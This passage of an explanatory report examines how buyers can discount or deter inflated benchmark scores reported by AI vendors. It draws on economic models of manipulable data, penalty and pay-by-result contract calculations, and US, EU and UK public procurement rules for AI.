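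AI testers may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did. Many publish their results, and firms that sell comparisons to buyers could lose customers if their scores proved unreliable. Even so, the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to give less weight to a test when the vendor chose and paid the tester. Buyers with similar needs could share the cost of a tester they choose themselves, and pay a second one to repeat a fifth of the tasks. The vendor may still have some influence. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, and a tester who depends on vendors for early access could lose it by annoying them.

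## How do vendors respond to discounts, penalties and procurement rules?

Vendors know that buyers discount scores, and they can adjust what they report. The earlier discount calculations don't account for this, because they treat each vendor's overstatement as a fixed amount that the buyer has to guess.

Suppose the average vendor overstates its score by 5 points, and buyers have learned to subtract 5 points from every score. An honest vendor whose system is worth 78 then gets an estimate of 73 and cannot sell to any company that requires at least 75. Overstating by 5 points would raise its estimate to the correct 78. Buyers' estimates are right on average, but every vendor has a reason to keep overstating. Under the shrinkage rule, with 64% of each difference credited to quality, an honest vendor's estimate would be 3.2 points too low. That would cost it $16,000 a year if a buyer pays $5,000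 a year for each point.

### A model of scores that vendors can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this feedback. Their own examples are credit scores, web searches and school tests, but the model carries over to AI vendors:

1. Each vendor has a true quality q and a gaming ability g. Gaming ability covers skill at tuning for a test, the budget for trying many set-ups and the willingness to do so. The vendor knows both numbers. The buyer knows only how much they vary between vendors.
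2. The buyer announces a rule, under which estimated quality is a weight w times the reported score, plus a constant. The buyer wants the estimates to be as close to q as possible.
3. The vendor sees the rule and decides how many points, b, to add to its score. Each added point raises the buyer's estimate by w. Adding b points costs the vendor b²/(2mg), where m measures how easy the test is to game.
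4. The next point costs b/(mg), so the vendor keeps adding points until that cost reaches w.

The result is:

**reported score = q + m × w × g**

Vendors overstate their results more when buyers pay more attention to scores. They also overstate more when the contract is bigger, because each point is then worth more to them.

If every vendor had the same gaming ability, they would all add the same number of points. The buyer could subtract that number and recover q exactly. The harm comes from differences in g, because a high score can then mean either a good system or a vendor that is good at gaming. If g is unrelated to q and the buyer picks the best constant, the buyer's average squared error is:

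**(1 − w)² × variance of q + m² × w⁴ × variance of g**

The first term is real quality that the buyer ignores, and the second is gaming that the buyer mistakes for quality. The second term grows with the fourth power of the weight, because a higher weight makes vendors overstate more and also makes the buyer believe more of the overstatement. In the similar sum that led to the shrinkage rule, the second term grew with the square of the weight.

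### Why buyers should use scores less than seems best

A buyer who has only ever seen honest scores would set w to 1. Vendors would then start gaming, and the buyer would find that scores predict quality less well and lower the weight. Vendors would game less in response, so the scores would deserve a little more weight again. The process can settle at a fixed point, where the weight is exactly right for the scores it produces:

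**w = variance of q / (variance of q + m² × w² × variance of g)**

Frankel and Kartik prove that the buyer does better by committing in advance to a weight below the fixed point. At the fixed point, the weight is already the best one for the scores vendors report, so a small cut barely reduces accuracy. The same cut also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

In their numerical example, quality and gaming have equal variances and m is 1. Buyers settle on a weight of 0.68, but the best weight to commit to is 0.59. The middle row of the table shows this case for systems whose quality varies by 3 points, and the other rows show it with m halved and doubled.

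| Spread of overstatement at w = 1 | Weight buyers settle on | Typical error | Best weight to commit to | Typical error | Weight that looks best afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 0.42 | 2.04 | 0.59 |

At the fixed point, the weight equals the share of score variance that comes from quality. From the first row to the last, the stakes quadruple and that share falls from 85% to 50%, although the systems are the same.

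When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, committing to the best weight reduces the average squared error by at most about 9%. In slides on the same paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that the gain can be far larger, with the settled weight almost useless and the committed one almost perfect. But that requires an almost perfect negative correlation between vendors' quality and their gaming ability.

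The buyer in Frankel and Kartik's model adjusts a continuous quantity, such as a price or the size of an order. A buyer who picks a single winner gains nothing by lowering the weight on every vendor's score equally, and has to shift that weight to something harder to game, such as the buyer's own test. If the vendor-reported score counts for 30 of 100 evaluation points instead of 60, the vendor benefits half as much from each point of overstatement.

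The model also assumes that gaming is pure waste. If a vendor improves its harness to raise its score and then ships that harness to customers, the effort is useful, and the buyer should put more weight on scores than the model suggests.

### Why the commitment is hard to keep

If buyers announce that they will give vendor-reported scores a weight of 0.59, and vendors believe them, the reported scores will be reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. A buyer who then switches to 0.74 cuts its typical error from 1.61 to 1.52 points. But if vendors expect the switch, they will game their scores more from the start, and the weight will drift back toward 0.68.

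A small buyer has even less reason to underweight the score. A vendor usually publishes one score for all buyers, so the weight one company gives it hardly affects how much the vendor games the test. If one company lowers its weight to 0.59 while all other buyers stay at 0.68, its typical error rises from 1.69 to 1.72. Frankel and Kartik likewise argue that a bank that underuses credit scores only puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. They therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point, and see room for government intervention or even collusion between buyers.

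Large buyers can influence vendors more than small ones can, and public agencies can also commit in advance to how they will judge offers. Procurement rules generally require an agency to use the criteria it has published, so it can't easily give reported scores more weight after the bids come in.

### Why honest results don't come out by themselves

An older theory suggests that buyers don't need these measures. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, argued in 1981 that sellers will reveal even bad news if buyers can verify it. Suppose five vendors have systems worth 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60, and each can either publish its true score or say nothing. If all stayed silent, buyers would value each system at the average, 70, so the vendor with 80 would rather publish. The average of the remaining four is then 67.5, so the vendors with 75 and 70 publish too. The average of the last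 two is 62.5, so the vendor with 65 also publishes. Buyers then know that the silent vendor has the worst system.

The argument depends on several assumptions that don't hold for AI scores. The most important is that a vendor can hide its score but can't inflate it. An AI vendor can publish a score that anyone could reproduce but that still overstates quality, because the vendor chose the test harness or reported its best run.

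Vendors can also hide poor results when buyers don't know which vendors ran the test. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 80, and 30% of vendors never ran the test. Buyers can't tell these vendors from the ones that ran it and did badly, so they value a silent vendor's system at about 67. Vendors with results below 67, about 35% of those that ran the test, then stay silent.

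For the theory to hold, testing and publishing must also be cheap, which isn't always true of AI tests, and buyers must notice missing results. Vendors can choose from hundreds of benchmarks, so not reporting a result on any one of them is weak evidence of a poor score. A buyer can bring the market closer to the theory by naming the test and set-up in its request for offers and treating a missing result as a failed one.

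### Strict audits can lead to uninformative tests

Checking a vendor's figures can have a side effect when the vendor also designs the test. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) studies a manager who wants headquarters to adopt an innovation. The manager designs the test, sees the result and can falsify it at a cost. Headquarters sometimes learns the true result through an audit. An AI vendor that picks its own benchmark is in much the same position.

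Suppose 30% of systems are good, and a buyer will purchase one only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The vendor designs a test that good systems always pass, so it only has to decide how many bad ones also pass.

If audits always reveal the true result, the vendor reports honestly but makes the test as easy as it can while a pass still persuades the buyer. The test then passes 43% of bad systems. A system that passes is good exactly half the time, which is just enough for a sale, and the buyer is no better off than without the test.

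Now suppose that audits sometimes fail to reveal the true result, and that the vendor falsely reports a pass for 20% of the systems that fail the test. Buyers trust a reported pass less, so to keep selling, the vendor has to make the test strict enough that no more than 29% of bad systems pass. When an audit reveals a true pass, the system is 60% likely to be good, and the buyer gains from having the test.

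Alonso and Câmara conclude that headquarters should tolerate some falsification to get a more informative test. They also recommend that one person design the test and another run it. This helps even if both want the same outcome, because the designer doesn't bear the burden of falsifying results and so has less reason to make the test easy.

Their advice changes if an unbiased person designs the test. Perfect audits are then best, because nobody is choosing an easy test. A buyer that sets its own test should therefore check the results as strictly as it can. Verifying only the vendor's figures may give a buyer accurate scores on uninformative tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek, described earlier, fit this pattern, but the advice comes from a purely theoretical model, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons for its choice of tests.

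### How large must a penalty be?

A buyer can also make overstatement expensive after the sale. Suppose a vendor would earn a profit V from the contract. It wins with probability P₀ if it is honest and P₁ if it overstates, and the buyer detects an overstatement by the winner with probability d. Overstating stops being profitable when the penalty reaches:

**penalty = V × (P₁ − P₀) / (P₁ × d)**

In the earlier example with two vendors, overstating its score by 2 points raised a vendor's chance of winning from 50% to 67% when quality varied by 3 points, and to 84% when it varied by 1. The penalty therefore has to be larger when vendors are closer in quality. If the contract is worth $100,000 in profit and the buyer detects one overstatement in five, the penalty must be at least $128,000 in the first case and $203,000 in the second to make overstating unprofitable.

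The chance of detection depends on how the buyer checks. In an acceptance test, for example, the vendor guarantees a score on the buyer's own tasks, and the buyer measures it before paying in full. An honest vendor can fall short by chance, so the contract has to allow a margin. The next table uses a margin at which an honest vendor fails 5% of the time. To account for wrongly imposed penalties, the denominator becomes P₁ × d − P₀ × 0.05.

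| Tasks in acceptance test | Chance of detecting a 2-point overstatement | Penalty needed, quality varies by 3 points | Penalty needed, quality varies by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | $288,000 | $421,000 |
| 400 | 26% | $115,000 | $177,000 |
| 1,600 | 64% | $43,000 | $67,000 |

With a small test, the penalty has to be several times the profit from the contract. An honest winner would have a 5% chance of paying the $288,000 penalty, an average cost of about $14,000. Vendors would probably raise their prices to cover this, and a small vendor that couldn't afford the penalty after one unlucky test might not bid at all.

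Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model of checks after the award shows what a buyer can do when penalties can't be that large. Suppose the buyer always discovers a false claim but can take back only 60% of the contract's value. A vendor with a poor system could claim to have the best one and, if it won, keep the other 40%. To make honesty worthwhile, the buyer must let a vendor making the weakest claim win at least 40% as often as one making the strongest, so it can't always pick the highest claim.

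As an earlier section described, the best rule with many vendors is to draw at random from a shortlist. With only a few, the buyer should pick the highest claim but limit the range of claims. If every score above 85 counts as 85, for example, a vendor gains nothing by inflating an 86 to a 92. The drawback is that the buyer sometimes misses the best system.

### Paying by result

A contract can tie the price to the measured score instead of setting a pass mark. The buyer might pay $15,000 less for each point the system falls below its guaranteed score, and $15,000 more for each point above it. In the earlier example, a point was worth $15,000 to the buyer over three years.

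Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so an honest vendor expects to lose nothing. A vendor that overstates by 2 points expects to lose $30,000, whatever the size of the test. The expected deduction needed to make that overstatement unprofitable is about $26,000 when quality varies by 3 points and $41,000 when it varies by 1, so the rate of $15,000 per point is enough in the first case but not in the second. A vendor facing an honest rival would still do best to overstate by about half a point in the first case and 1.5 points in the second.

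A larger test is still useful because it reduces risk for both sides. With 100 tasks, luck alone would typically move the price up or down by $60,000, compared with $30,000 for 400 tasks.

Payment by result also requires the right measure of success. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI tool that helped officials in Colorado's unemployment benefits system gather facts. The officials liked the tool, and results looked better than historical figures, but it saved no time compared with the control group. A contract that paid for user satisfaction or for improvement on past figures might have rewarded the vendor for a benefit the tool didn't deliver.

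### Contracts that forbid testing

None of these penalties works if the buyer can't test the product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with experts in AI governance on its staff, that nearly bought an AI platform under a license forbidding any "test or review" of the system. Because the vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, Ho and colleagues think it may have been standard wording that other customers accept.

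A buyer also needs the right to test again when the vendor changes the model, because otherwise the vendor could pass an acceptance test with one model and deliver the service with another. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that a buyer who is notified of a model's retirement still doesn't know whether the replacement works. Zava advises buyers to negotiate access to the new model while the old one is running, and to have their own tests ready.

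### What public buyers ask for

Governments are large enough buyers to influence vendors, and their procurement rules are public. The table shows the main rules for AI purchases in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda on using and buying AI, April 2025 | In force as executive guidance | The agency's own tests for high-impact uses |
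| OMB memorandum on unbiased AI, 2025 | In force as executive guidance | The vendor's documents |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause for language models | In effect since October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow | The agency may run its own tests |
| US Federal Acquisition Regulation | In force, under revision | The vendor's records and the agency's checks |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, with duties phased in | The vendor's own assessment for most high-risk systems |
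| UK Procurement Act 2023 | In force since February 2025 | The buyer's performance measures after the award |

None of these rules requires an outside party to test a product before the government buys it, except for some biometric systems in the EU.

The strictest US requirements cover what OMB calls high-impact AI. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies must test these systems under realistic conditions before use and monitor them afterwards. They must also assess each system's expected benefits and risks in writing, and someone independent within the agency must review the assessment. Contracts must let agencies meet these duties, so an agency couldn't accept the law school's license for a high-impact system. For other language models, the vendor's model card and similar documents may be enough.

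### The new US contract clause

The GSA, which arranges many purchases for other agencies, has gone further and written a right to test into its contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated assessments of a language model for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. According to Zava, the tests can cover the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools to run them.

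The GSA's AI contract clause applies when a language model is an important part of the product and handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a vendor's standard ban on testing would have no effect.

A June 2026 draft of a GSA contract clause would have let the government test AI systems without warning and without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secret tests are harder to game, so they lower m, which represents the ease of gaming in Frankel and Kartik's model.

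The clause also requires the vendor to report any change to the model that makes performance materially worse, within seven days of identifying it. Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. Zava notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and that a reseller whose supplier retires a model has weaker duties.

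The clause has limits as a deterrent. Suspension costs a vendor at most its remaining profit from the contract. By the earlier calculation, losing that profit would deter a 2-point overstatement only if the agency ran a test of more than 400 tasks. According to Will, if a contract is terminated for cause, the clause also caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order. The right to test can affect the choice of vendor only if the agency uses it before the award.

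Other recent US guidance focuses less on performance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on an October 2026 memorandum that supports the president's directives on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

### Older rules and how agencies use them

General US procurement law already contains most of the tools described above. Ho and colleagues list provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that require agencies to check whether supplies and services meet the contract and let them demand a test of an unproven product before committing to a full order. Vendors must keep evidence that what they deliver meets the contract's quality requirements. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the government has begun formal rulemaking to streamline the regulation, so some details may change.

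Two older statutes also require agencies to measure their programs' results and plan evaluations, but Ho and colleagues found that these laws have had little effect on the evaluation of AI. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affected people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentioned none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff.

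Agencies also game their own measures. After a 1993 law required them to set performance goals, some learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. An official who has recommended an AI system has a similar reason to choose an easy acceptance test. Ho and colleagues add that the AI-specific duties rest on executive guidance, which any administration can withdraw.

### European and British practice

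Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must state its accuracy in the instructions for use, and for most kinds of high-risk system the maker also carries out the required assessment itself. Remote facial identification is one of the exceptions and may need an outside assessor. The EU also offers public buyers optional model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025, which provide for audits of the supplier.

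British law focuses more on what happens after the purchase. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, a public body must set at least three performance indicators, then assess the supplier against them and publish the results at least once a year. The rule isn't specific to AI and doesn't require a test before the award. But the published results could give later buyers the record they need to discount a particular vendor's claims, if the indicators measure how well the system works and not just whether the supplier delivered it on time.
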